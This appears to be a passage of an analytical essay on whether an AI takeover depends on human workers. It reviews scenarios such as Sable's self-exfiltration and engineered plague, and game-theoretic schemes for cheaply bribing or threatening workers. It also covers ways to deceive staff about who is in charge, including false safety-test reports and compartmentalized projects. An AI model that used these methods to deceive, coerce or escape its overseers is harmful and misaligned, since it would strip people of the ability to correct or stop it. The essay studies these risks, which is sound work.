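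In AI 2027, people hand power to Agent-5 mainly because they are afraid of China and because its advice keeps working. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a more dramatic story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which steals a copy of itself that then runs in secret on 2,000 GPUs. Sable befriends lonely people, earns money by posing as a remote freelancer, and bribes researchers to gain access to biological laboratories. It also gets someone to put advanced robots in a remote barn.

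In the scenario Scott Alexander describes in *Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, an AI called Sable does not try to kill everyone at once, because it needs people to maintain the data centers. Its main worry is that other developers will build rival AIs. So it releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and, a month later, gives people an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Existing drugs treat only eight of the twelve, and the drugs are in short supply. A smaller version of Sable can work out a cure for one patient in about an hour, so people devote every GPU in the world to running it.

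According to SuperSummary, Sable wants a virus that will let it choose whom to save. After six months a tenth of humanity is dead, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. A year later the cancers return, and factories start making androids to replace people who have died. For a while a shrinking human population runs the world's infrastructure alongside the machines. Three years after its creation, Sable learns how to redesign itself, becomes superintelligent and soon no longer needs people.

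People in this story keep the data centers running and give Sable the world's computing power because they think it is treating the plague. Even someone who suspected that Sable was behind the plague would find it hard to switch Sable off, because that would mean giving up the cure. The plague therefore undermines the last of the five conditions, that people can bear the consequences of stopping. Shulman's biological weapon does the same, but it works only if people know who is threatening them, whereas Sable's plague works better if they don't.

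### Temporary and lasting use of workers

| Scenario | What people supply | Why they continue | What they believe | When the AI stops needing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, hidden AIs | Chips, power, factories and robots | Economic benefits and fear of rivals | Their AIs are aligned | Once it has enough robots and automated factories |
| Shulman, bargaining AIs | Infrastructure and workers | Threats, and offers of technology | They are dealing with an AI that may keep its word | Once it has robots that can survive without people |
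| Karnofsky | Property, servers and robots | Money, threats, promises or ignorance | Some know they are helping AIs and others do not | He gives no date, but the AIs build up robots and weapons |
| *AI 2027* | Construction work and political approval | High pay and fear of China | The AI is on their side | By late 2029 |
| Sable | Upkeep and computing power | They need its cures | The AI is trying to save them | About three years after its creation |

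In all of these scenarios, the AI uses people while it acquires machines to replace them. Someone who accepts the argument from dependence could therefore still defend a weaker version of it. On this view, people could have stopped the AI until the robots arrived, and failed only because it had fooled, frightened or paid them. Their defeat became final when the robots arrived. *AI 2027* is the hardest scenario to reconcile with this view, because people lose their last plausible chance to stop the AI about a year before the robots arrive in large numbers.

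Such a defense would not be available if an AI permanently ruled a working population, because the AI would still need people while they kept obeying it. The reply to the argument from dependence is therefore strongest here, but there are few published scenarios of this kind. Karnofsky counts people as defeated if the AIs have "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained" them, but he does not describe a society of enslaved workers. The closest scenario is the society of workers with earpieces that Cotra and Lee discussed. They asked how soon it would be possible and how many workers it would take, not what would stop the workers from walking out.

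Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Viet Cong beat much better equipped armies. Shulman replied that AI would be very good at suppressing rebels, because it could monitor everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones. He said that if a government had surrendered its territory to an AI, any revolt could be over as soon as it began. He also mentioned an idea from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which each person carries a device that an AI can use to kill them.

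An AI that depended on human workers could not kill many of them without losing labor it needed. Patel made a similar point about colonies, whose rulers had to keep the population alive because it was much of what made the territory valuable. Surveillance would probably be more useful to such an AI than killing, because it could identify the organizers before a strike began.

Ruling human workers permanently would be harder in other ways too. An AI that needs people for only two years can motivate them with promises it will never have to keep, and it only has to deceive them for that long. If it needs them indefinitely, it must keep them healthy, train their successors and make sure no later generation rebels. Its need for workers would at least give people some lasting protection against extinction, which they lose in the other scenarios once robots can replace them.

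The kind of rule an AI would need depends largely on robotics. In the debate with Cotra, Lee suggested that the human hand might always be better at certain tasks, partly because living tissue can repair itself. If he is right, an AI that seized power could need human workers for decades or forever. Slow progress in robotics would give people longer to resist, but an AI that had already taken control would also have to rule over workers for much longer.

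### Plausible steps and unlikely stories

A scenario can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. Adding detail often makes a scenario more convincing, even though it cannot make the scenario more likely.

Gary Marcus argues in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* that the scenario persuades more through narrative technique than through forecasting. Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, makes a related criticism of the Sable story, saying that each new twist gives readers another chance to decide it sounds crazy. He also thinks the twists are unnecessary, because people will hand the economy over to AI even without a plague.

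Yudkowsky and Soares accept the arithmetic. In *One Extinction Scenario*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they write that it takes only a few choices before any particular path becomes very unlikely. They reply that many paths lead to the same place. A person playing against a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, but can predict who will win. They say in *Why did you pick this setup?* that they chose this story because it was plausible and easy to write, and that the real case for their conclusion is in the first part of the book. They also made the story unusually slow so that it would be easier to follow, as they explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*

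*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* argues that blocking any one path to takeover would probably achieve little. It predicts that even if the world had secured its DNA laboratories and the internet, a superintelligence would find another way, perhaps by buying robots to build a secret laboratory or by starting a religion.

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to write *AI 2027*. They call it one of many possible futures, say they are much less certain about events after 2026, and invite critics to write their own scenarios. They defend its detail by saying that it made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. Shulman defends detail differently, arguing that if a takeover is at all likely, it should not be very hard to outline roughly how one could happen.

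All of these scenarios require large numbers of people to keep working, so evidence that people would stop would count against every one of them. Pointing out that there are many scenarios would not be a good reply to that evidence.

The comparison with chess is also less convincing for the period when the AI still needs people. Sable is not superintelligent for its first three years, so it might not find a way around every obstacle during that time. The comparison fits *AI 2027* better, because Agent-5 is far more intelligent than any human before the zones start mass-producing robots.

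## Pay, promises and threats

The simplest way for an AI to keep people at work is to pay them. People often work for employers they dislike, and an employer only has to offer more than they could get elsewhere. Suppose a technician's work is worth $10,000 an hour to an AI, and the technician could earn $40 an hour in another job. If enough other people can do the work and would accept $41, the AI can pay $41. The technicians could use the $10,000 value to bargain for higher pay only if they formed a chokepoint, meaning the AI couldn't get the work done without them.

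When technicians are scarce, their pay rises, perhaps by a lot, but the AI keeps running. Higher pay also gives the technicians more to lose by leaving. A technician who moves to the other job, at $40 an hour, gives up $1 an hour if they were earning $41 and $80 an hour if they were earning $120.

Each technician also has a selfish reason to ignore the harm the AI may do. If a takeover would hurt eight billion people, a technician who helps gets the whole wage but bears only a tiny part of the harm. This problem can remain even in a small group whose members would all be badly harmed and could stop the AI if enough of them refused.

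### Buying a group for almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that bribing a group that decides by vote can cost almost nothing if the briber can reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

In Dal Bó's example, a developer wants to buy a green area from three neighbors at a very low price and cover it with houses. All three would hate this, and the sale needs two votes. The developer promises each neighbor a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss if that vote is decisive. Each neighbor now does better by voting yes, whatever the other two do. So all three vote yes, no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets approval for three pennies.

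Dal Bó mentions union members voting on a strike as another decision of this kind, and his model also applies to people deciding whether to keep an AI running. Suppose 100 technicians run a plant for an AI, and the plant halts if at least 40 refuse to work. Each technician would lose the equivalent of $10 if the plant ran. The AI promises each technician $11 for working if that one person's refusal would have halted the plant, and one cent for working otherwise.

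| How many of the other 99 refuse | Result for a technician who works | Result for a technician who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 38 or fewer | The plant runs: −$10 + $0.01 = −$9.99 | The plant runs: −$10 |
| Exactly 39 | The plant runs: −$10 + $11 = $1 | The plant halts: $0 |
| 40 or more | The plant halts: $0.01 | The plant halts: $0 |

Working is better in every row, so all 100 technicians work, whatever they expect their colleagues to do. Since one refusal would have changed nothing, the AI owes each of them a cent. It pays $1 in total, and the technicians together have lost $1,000.

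A technician who could halt the plant alone would have held out for more than $10, so the AI pays less for all 100 than it would for that one. Agreeing among themselves to refuse doesn't help the technicians either, because each still gains by breaking the agreement. This is true even if exactly 39 others keep to it, since the AI has promised to more than make up for the loss. The AI would make this offer even if running the plant were worth only $2 to it.

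### How the offer can fail

If exactly 39 technicians refused, the other 61 would all be decisive, and the AI would owe them $671. The AI never expects to make this payment, but the technicians have to believe that it has the money, would hand it over, and would count the refusals honestly. Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps her promises, and suggests that a briber who deals with many committees over the years might do so to protect her reputation. An AI that had paid wages through a respectable company for ten years might have such a reputation, but one that had just revealed itself would not.

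The AI must also be able to see who worked. Dal Bó finds that when votes are secret, the briber can be sure of winning only by fully compensating a bare majority. In the plant, the AI would have to pay $11 to each of the 61 technicians it needs, for a total of $671 instead of $1. It would have to pay the same if it could see who worked but could only make a simple offer, such as a flat sum for turning up. A smaller flat sum might be enough, but the AI couldn't be sure of it. If it offered everyone a cent, 40 technicians could keep refusing because each would know that giving in would restart the plant. Most employers can see who has come to work, but they may not be able to tell whether a technician did a repair slowly or badly on purpose.

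A binding pact would protect the technicians better than talk. If they had signed a contract under which anyone who worked owed the others $50, the AI would have to add more than $50 to each offer. Dal Bó shows that voters who can make such contracts before the briber arrives can raise the price of a bribe as high as they like, if they have enough money to back the contracts and some way to enforce them. He thinks political parties may partly serve this purpose. A union that can fine members for crossing a picket line does something similar, as long as the courts uphold its rules.

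The cheap offer also fails when a single refusal is enough to halt the plant, because each worker is then decisive and the AI has to pay $1,100. If it takes two refusals, the price falls back to $1. Someone who needs even one ally to stop an AI may therefore get almost nothing for their power, unless the two can commit to acting together.

So far the technicians have cared only about whether the plant runs. Dal Bó also considers people who mind how they themselves vote, because of their conscience or because others will see. Suppose each technician would feel $3 worth of shame at working for the AI, whether or not the plant ran. The AI must now pay each of them for the shame as well as the cent, which costs $301 in total. If the shame were worth $100, the cheapest option would be to win over 61 technicians at a little more than $110 each, for about $6,700. The AI can therefore bribe people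 very cheaply when they hate only what it will do, but not when they hate working for it.

### Private offers and exclusive contracts

Dal Bó accepts that a briber may not always be able to explain such a complicated offer quickly and safely. An AI that could talk to every worker separately would probably have less trouble doing so.

Software already sets pay person by person. Popular Information's *How companies are using AI to pay workers as little as possible* describes 2023 research by Veena Dubal, who found that ride-hailing and delivery companies collect data on where workers live, when they usually work and how much they aim to earn. The companies use the data to pay people differently in ways the workers can't see, and may offer less to someone who is likely to accept anyway. According to Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, systems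 that may affect wages are spreading beyond gig work. Unlike pay in Dal Bó's model, this pay doesn't depend on what other workers decide, but it does show that an employer can make secret, individual offers to a very large workforce.

An AI could also use contracts to take away its workers' alternatives. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) considers a monopoly with 100 customers and a possible rival that needs 15 of them to be viable. If 86 customers sign exclusive contracts with the monopoly, only 14 are left and the rival stays out. A customer who expects the others to sign expects no rival to appear, and so loses nothing by signing too.

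An AI could also hire so many workers that a competitor could not find enough staff. If a company run by people needed 15 technicians to compete with the AI's plant, and 100 were available, the AI could sign up 86 and leave only 14. The technicians would then have no other employer to go to, so they would be worse off if any later negotiation with the AI failed.

Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected part of the original analysis in 2000. In their reply, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) thanked them and stressed that exclusion of this kind pays only under limited conditions, because customers or suppliers normally charge too much for signing.

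Landeo and Spier, in *Naked Exclusion: An Experimental Study of Contracts with Externalities*, tested this with people playing the buyers and the seller. When the seller had to offer every buyer the same terms, letting the buyers talk to each other made exclusion less successful and led the seller to offer better terms. When the seller could treat buyers differently and the buyers could talk, exclusion became more common, and sellers more often tried to divide the buyers. If workers behave like these buyers, talking to each other will protect them much better when their employer has to pay everyone equally than when it can pay them differently.

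### AI systems as managers

People may tolerate treatment from an AI that they would resent from a person. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people do repeated production tasks in a workplace built inside the video game Minecraft. Each person worked under a human manager, an AI manager, or a combination of the two. The AI, which the researchers had trained on principles written by people, gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40 percent without reducing workers' motivation or sense of fairness.

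The researchers explain this by a weaker emotional reaction to being judged by an AI. They worry that an AI's apparent impartiality could allow "silent exploitation", because nobody gets angry enough to object. Anger at an unfair boss often helps start a strike, so workers might be less inclined to stop work under an AI manager, even if it hadn't persuaded them of anything.

This single experiment used a game and tested a stingy manager rather than a hostile one. People who aren't bothered by a low rating from software may react very differently if they learn that the software is trying to take over. The result is more relevant to the long period before anyone learns that.

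### Agents that hire people

AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, can already advertise for human workers. The best-known site for this is RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026. Its page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles, but a profile takes little effort to create and doesn't mean that its owner has found work.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 listings that were public on February 20. Of these, 99 had come through channels meant for software, though people can use them too. The listings offered 12,049 places, and workers had filled fewer than 3 percent of them. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no places filled. As a test, one of the researchers did a small task, following an Instagram page, and was never paid.

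The market was larger by May 31, but AI agents seemed to account for little of it. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 981 listings. All but one were on RentAHuman, and two rival websites were almost empty. Requesters had canceled 531 of the listings. Of the 779 that advertised a real task, only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and these came from 20 display names. Even these labels don't show that an AI was acting on its own.

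The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers, a reporter at WIRED, offered to work for AI agents for $5 an hour. No agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs himself, and one agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic on behalf of a startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

Listings on the website with a median price of $25 attracted tens of thousands of applications, so a worker who turned one down would have been easy to replace. The applicants also had no reliable way to tell whether an AI was hiring them, since the website labeled 300 of the 303 February listings as coming from a human, including all 99 from the software channels. It would still be a stretch to conclude from this that an AI could recruit the staff of a power station.

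### Why an AI's promises are hard to believe

Someone who works for an AI may have trouble making it pay. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so it is unclear whether the worker's contract is with the agent's developer, the owner of the account or the website. RentAHuman partly gets around this by holding the payment in escrow until the requester approves the work. An AI could also pay in advance. Measures like these are probably enough for ordinary wages.

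Once an AI had taken over, no court or website could make it keep an earlier promise to treat people well. It might still keep its word for as long as it needed people's trust. Suppose a group's work is worth $100 a day to an AI, which promises to pay them at the end of each day. If it ever fails to pay, they will never work for it again. Each day there is a 90 percent chance that the AI will still need them the next day, so by paying it gets nine more days of work on average.

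If the wage is $90, the AI saves $90 by cheating today and loses nine days on which it would have made $10 each, so it breaks even. At any higher wage it does better to cheat. The most it can credibly promise is therefore 90 percent of what the work is worth. That limit falls to $50 if the chance of needing people the next day falls to 50 percent, and to $10 if the chance falls to 10 percent, so an AI that is about to get robots can credibly promise very little.

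The problem is even worse if everyone knows the day the robots will arrive. The AI has no reason to pay on the last day, so nobody will work that day. It then has no reason to pay on the day before either, and so on back to the start. Real people rarely reason that far ahead, but they might well stop trusting the AI some time before the robots arrive.

Mohseni's bargaining model implies the same thing. An AI that cared nothing for people but depended on them totally might sincerely promise them a quarter of all resources forever. It might then want to break that promise once it was independent enough to do better alone.

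An AI could make its promises more credible by leaving people in control of something it would always need, or by putting off building the robots that would replace them. It might also value keeping its word for its own sake, but people would find this hard to check, and an AI that didn't value it would have good reason to pretend it did. So a government or a well-informed union would be unwise to give up its power to stop an AI in exchange for a promised share of the future.

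An individual technician can work for the AI without trusting its long-term promises, as long as it pays each month's wages on time. The fact that the AI can't bind itself to keep its promises is therefore a serious obstacle to an open deal with humanity, such as the one Shulman imagines, but only a small obstacle to hiring people one at a time.

### When threats work

A threat is easier to believe if carrying it out would do little harm to whoever makes it. If an AI threatened to kill the technicians it depended on, they might defy it, because killing them would also harm the AI. A threat to dismiss one of them, or to cut off the pay of everyone who walked out, would be much more credible.

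Every threat also contains a promise that people who obey won't be harmed. The promise doesn't have to be very believable if the threat is bad enough. Suppose people think they have a 90 percent chance of dying if they refuse an AI's demand, and a 60 percent chance if they obey, because the AI may not keep its word. They are still better off obeying. But if they think the AI will kill them anyway once robots can replace them, they have nothing to lose by refusing. Such threats may therefore be least effective when the AI is close to no longer needing people.

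Threats can split a group just as bribes can. Even if the AI could punish only one of the 100 technicians, it could get them all to work, as long as the punishment was worse than the $10 each would lose if the plant ran. It would number them and announce that it will punish the lowest-numbered refuser. Technician 1 would work, because refusing would certainly bring punishment. Technician 2 would expect technician 1 to work, and so would face the same certain punishment for refusing and would work too. The same reasoning applies to everyone up to technician 100, so the AI would never have to punish anyone.

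This threat is more fragile than Dal Bó's bribe, because every technician except the first must be confident about what those above them will do. If number 1 refused anyway, the other 99 could refuse safely, so one brave person could free everybody if the others knew that the AI could punish only once. The AI would also have to find out who had refused, which would be easier if it were watching everyone.

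### Would people refuse at any price?

Many people would say that no amount of money could get them to work for an AI they knew was hostile, and some would surely mean it. Dal Bó allows for committee members who never take bribes, and we can work out how many such technicians it would take to make a difference in the plant.

Suppose the plant halts if 40 of the 100 technicians refuse to work, and 38 refuse whatever the AI offers. One more refusal wouldn't halt the plant, so none of the other 62 is decisive, and the AI can keep them all at work for a total of 62 cents. If 39 refuse on principle, each of the other 61 is decisive, and the total rises to $671. So the objection that some people can't be bought holds only if there are nearly enough of them to stop the AI by themselves and the AI can't replace them with people who can be bought.

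Some evidence suggests that people will take dubious work for modest pay. Mehta and Deshkumar found that a RentAHuman listing that asked workers to create email accounts in bulk, a common step in fraud, drew 87 applications. Another, which offered $60 for help with the one-time passcodes that protect online accounts, drew 79. The applicants may not have understood what they were applying for. Helping a swindler is also very different from helping to overthrow humanity, though an AI would need only the people who were willing.

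The objection is much stronger if people believe that the AI will kill them. The AI can offer a decisive technician $11 to make up for a loss of $10, but no wage can compensate them for dying. Suppose a technician would lose $500 in pay by refusing, and values survival at $10 million. Refusing is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving the technician's life. The chance could easily be that high in a plant with 100 technicians, but this is much less likely if the AI has thousands of other plants. People might still keep working because each was sure that the rest would. But the AI could no longer make working the better choice whatever the others did, so talking to one another could now help them refuse together.

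A takeover doesn't have to kill anyone. Suppose an AI made all the important decisions, paid people generously and otherwise left them alone. Some people would find this intolerable, and others would hardly notice the change from their previous government. The workers in *AI 2027* know that an AI is directing them, and they move to the special economic zones for the salaries. Many people would probably refuse to serve an AI that they expected to kill them, but they seem much less likely to refuse if it appeared to be a good employer.

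## Deception about who is in charge

Many people would refuse to work for an AI they knew was hostile, but they can't refuse for that reason if they don't know about it. Deceiving workers may therefore be cheaper for an AI than paying them well, and safer than threatening them, as long as they don't discover the facts that would make them quit.

Workers could be ignorant of the principal, the person or system they are ultimately working for. For example, a technician may think she works for an ordinary cloud company when an AI secretly controls it. She could also be ignorant of the principal's aims, if she knows that an AI runs the company but wrongly believes that it wants what its developers want. Or she could be ignorant of what her work will lead to. Most of the people who built the first atomic bombs knew that they were working for the American government and that it wanted to win the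 war, but they didn't know what their work would lead to.

The first condition for leverage is that people know whom their work serves. That condition fails when workers don't know who or what is in charge, or what it is trying to achieve. A technician who trusts the AI thinks she is serving the public when she is serving the AI's own goals.

Neither kind of ignorance makes the AI less dependent on human workers. Suppose again that a plant halts if 40 of its 100 technicians refuse to work, and that 40 of them would refuse to serve a hostile AI. The plant halts if those 40 know that a hostile AI is in charge, and keeps running if they don't. The AI needs the technicians equally in both cases, and its independence in Mohseni's model would be the same.

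### Crypto AG

From 1970 to 2018, almost none of the employees of Crypto AG, a Swiss company, knew that they were working for foreign spies. The company sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, rigged the machines to make customers' messages easy to decrypt. Miller (2020) tells the story in *The intelligence coup of the century*, using the two agencies' internal histories.

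According to the Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, each agency owned half of the company from June 12, 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from June 30, 1994. The agencies paid the founder about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies and shares that didn't name their holders. Only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, confirms that the employees, among others, didn't know about the new ownership.

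The agencies needed these employees, who numbered more than 250 by the mid-1970s, because spies couldn't run a technology company by themselves. But even one engineer could do the agencies serious harm. In 1977 the US National Security Agency (NSA) complained that it could suddenly no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. An engineer named Peter Frutiger had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines on his trips to Damascus. He had long suspected that the company was working with German intelligence, and the chief executive fired him.

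Most employees had little chance of discovering the secret, but the engineers who worked on the codes kept coming close. They could see flaws in the designs that managers wouldn't let them fix. When the company hired an engineer named Mengia Caflisch in 1978, the NSA worried that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She later designed a code so strong that the NSA feared it would be unreadable, and the company had built 50 machines with it before managers noticed.

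The agencies dealt with these suspicions partly by giving the engineers a less damaging explanation. The chief executive told some of the research staff that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean the German government was imposing limits, which seemed to quiet them. The agencies also recruited a respected Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, told him the truth and made him the company's scientific adviser. His reputation made it hard for the engineers to challenge the designs he gave them.

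Some employees stayed despite their doubts. Juerg Spoerndli, an engineer who had doubts about the codes, told Miller he used to reassure himself that it might be better if "the good guys" in America knew what dictators were doing. Caflisch stayed until 1995. Engineers who suspected that a hostile AI owned their company would find it harder to see the AI as one of the good guys.

### North Koreans in remote jobs

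North Korea uses false identities to place its citizens in remote jobs at Western companies. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that there are thousands of these IT workers and that the North Korean government takes 85 to 90 percent of what they bring in. Their schemes raised nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*.

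The employers usually think they have hired someone in their own country. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes how Christina Chapman kept company laptops in her home so that North Koreans could use them from abroad while seeming to work in the United States. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

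A similar scheme ran from about 2021 until October 2024 and reached more than 100 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Its American organizers created shell companies with no employees, which made the North Koreans look like the staff of legitimate businesses.

An AI posing as a remote worker would need much the same help as the North Koreans who already do this. The FBI reports that they pay Americans to appear on camera, attend job interviews, give fingerprints and take urine tests. Only some of these helpers know what they are part of. The North Koreans also pass entire jobs to freelancers, usually in or near Pakistan, India and Nigeria, for a fraction of the salary. So a programmer in Lagos might do honest work for an American company without knowing that most of the pay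 goes to North Korea's government, which is building nuclear weapons.

The authorities have caught many of the people involved, but the schemes have continued. When investigators began finding the houses where helpers kept the laptops, the North Koreans spread the laptops across more houses. The FBI warns that no single sign reliably identifies these workers and that aggressive screening would also reject honest applicants. In October 2026, South Korean police disclosed their first suspected case, a worker whom a private company had hired the year before (Park, 2026, *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*).

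These schemes show that a hidden principal can get thousands of jobs and hire people to help with them, but not that it could run a country this way. A company that discovers a North Korean on its payroll can fire him, but an AI that ran the company would be harder to remove.

### Trusting an AI with other aims

An AI doesn't have to hide behind a front if people believe it shares their aims. In Shulman's quiet takeover, for example, people think they have solved alignment and know that AIs are doing much of the work.

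When an AI still needs people, its good work is weak evidence that it has good aims. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company's AI is misaligned, and the AI then works well for a year. An aligned AI would almost certainly do that, but so would a misaligned one that wanted the company to keep running it. If both were equally likely to work well, the manager's estimate should still be 10 percent, though many people would probably trust the AI more by then.

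A recent experiment gives some evidence of this. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid people to use it. During the first four weeks, when it had no hidden political instructions, average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then secretly instructed it to argue against some users' political views for eight weeks. These users became slightly more likely to say that it seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as users whose chatbot had no such instructions. Participants knew they were in a study, which may have made them less worried about bias than they would be at work.

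### Persuasion in the open

AI systems are very good at changing people's minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about an unrelated topic.

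| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters.

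In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. AI can therefore influence what people do as well as what they say they believe, at least when little money is at stake.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

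### Persuasion in secret

In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change people's views without making its purpose obvious. They randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups, all of which used a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, users in one of these two groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

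Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

The covert chatbot had few chances to make its case. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users in its group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also brief, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Users whose earlier conversations suggested more openings saw more of the arguments but were no more persuaded, so rarity alone doesn't explain the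 result.

This is good evidence against one way an AI might win people over. If it dropped hints favoring robot factories into unrelated conversations, such as those about recipes or tax returns, it would probably change few minds. It could push harder, but people would be more likely to notice.

But an AI that hides its aims doesn't need to hide that it is trying to persuade people. It can openly recommend building more power plants and give true reasons, while hiding why it wants them. In the open conversation, the chatbot changed people's minds even though they could easily tell it was trying to persuade them. So the 21-point result may be the better guide for an AI that people consult as an adviser. People would have to ask for its advice. Few do that about basic income, but many managers might do it about their company's plans. If the effect wore off, the AI could persuade them again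 the next time they asked.

### Believing a false report

Much of the deception in a takeover might involve no persuasion. An AI could report that a safety test had gone well when it hadn't, which is different from changing someone's political views.

An AI that manages a data center has frequent chances to mislead people, because they keep asking it what is happening there. It also has no settled opinions to overcome, since nobody has a long-held view about last night's test of the backup generators, whereas someone who has opposed basic income for years has arguments ready. It hardly matters if people forget a report after a week, because they will have received another by then.

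A false report about a generator is easier to disprove than an opinion about basic income, though, because an engineer can go and see whether the generator starts. A false report is therefore safest for the AI when people can't check it, or when they rely on the same AI to check it, as in Shulman's scenario, where the AIs control the software that is supposed to expose them.

People may not be able to spot a false report by reading it. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The study involved strangers chatting briefly about policy, so engineers would probably do better with reports about their own equipment. They might not do much better with reports about the inner workings of an AI.

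Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could look for covert persuasion by comparing a chatbot's answers over time, since the persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Auditors could also compare an AI's reports with measurements that it can't alter, but they would need instruments and computers that the AI doesn't control. People would have to keep paying for these checks even if they found nothing for years.

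### Can a deception of millions last?

A natural objection is that nobody can fool millions of people forever. Suppose an AI secretly directs a million workers, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of finding proof and publishing it. The chance that at least one does so is about 63 percent within a year and nearly 100 percent within ten.

In this calculation, one published proof ends the deception, but Crypto AG's deception survived several exposures. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Buehler, who didn't know the machines were rigged. After his release he told Swiss reporters about his suspicions, and in 1994 he appeared in a television report along with Frutiger. The Baltimore Sun published more details in 1995. At least half a dozen countries canceled or suspended their contracts, but Iran started buying again almost immediately. The company's chief executive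 had gone on television to deny the charges, and according to the CIA's history, he may have saved the operation.

But Crypto AG is an extreme example, and many other deceptions must have failed too early to become famous. News that an AI was secretly taking over would also concern everyone, while few people had reason to care who owned a Swiss maker of cipher machines.

The best reply to the objection is that the deception only needs to last until the AI has some other way to keep people at work, such as control of the government. If a deception has a 20 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 64 percent chance of lasting two years but only an 11 percent chance of lasting ten.

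The AI would have to gain this other form of control while still deceiving people, and the extra activity would give them more to notice. If that doubled the yearly chance of failure to 40 percent, the chance of the deception lasting two years would fall to 36 percent. The reply is therefore most convincing if the AI gains control through steps that people take willingly and in public, such as giving it more government work because it does the work well, and least convincing if the AI needs people for decades and can keep them working only by deceiving them.

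The full story of Crypto AG's secret came out in February 2020, about two years after the CIA sold off the company's assets.

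## Projects whose workers do not know the purpose

An employer who can hide a project's purpose from its workers does not need to hide who is paying for it. The usual way to hide the purpose is compartmentalization, which means dividing the project so that each worker knows only what their own task requires. For example, a machinist can make a valve from a drawing without knowing what kind of plant will use it.

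The organizers split the project into tasks that people can do without seeing the rest. They either give the workers a cover story, a false but believable account of what the work is for, or just say that the purpose is secret. Eventually somebody has to fit the pieces together, and it is hard to do that without being a knowing participant, someone who understands the project's real purpose.

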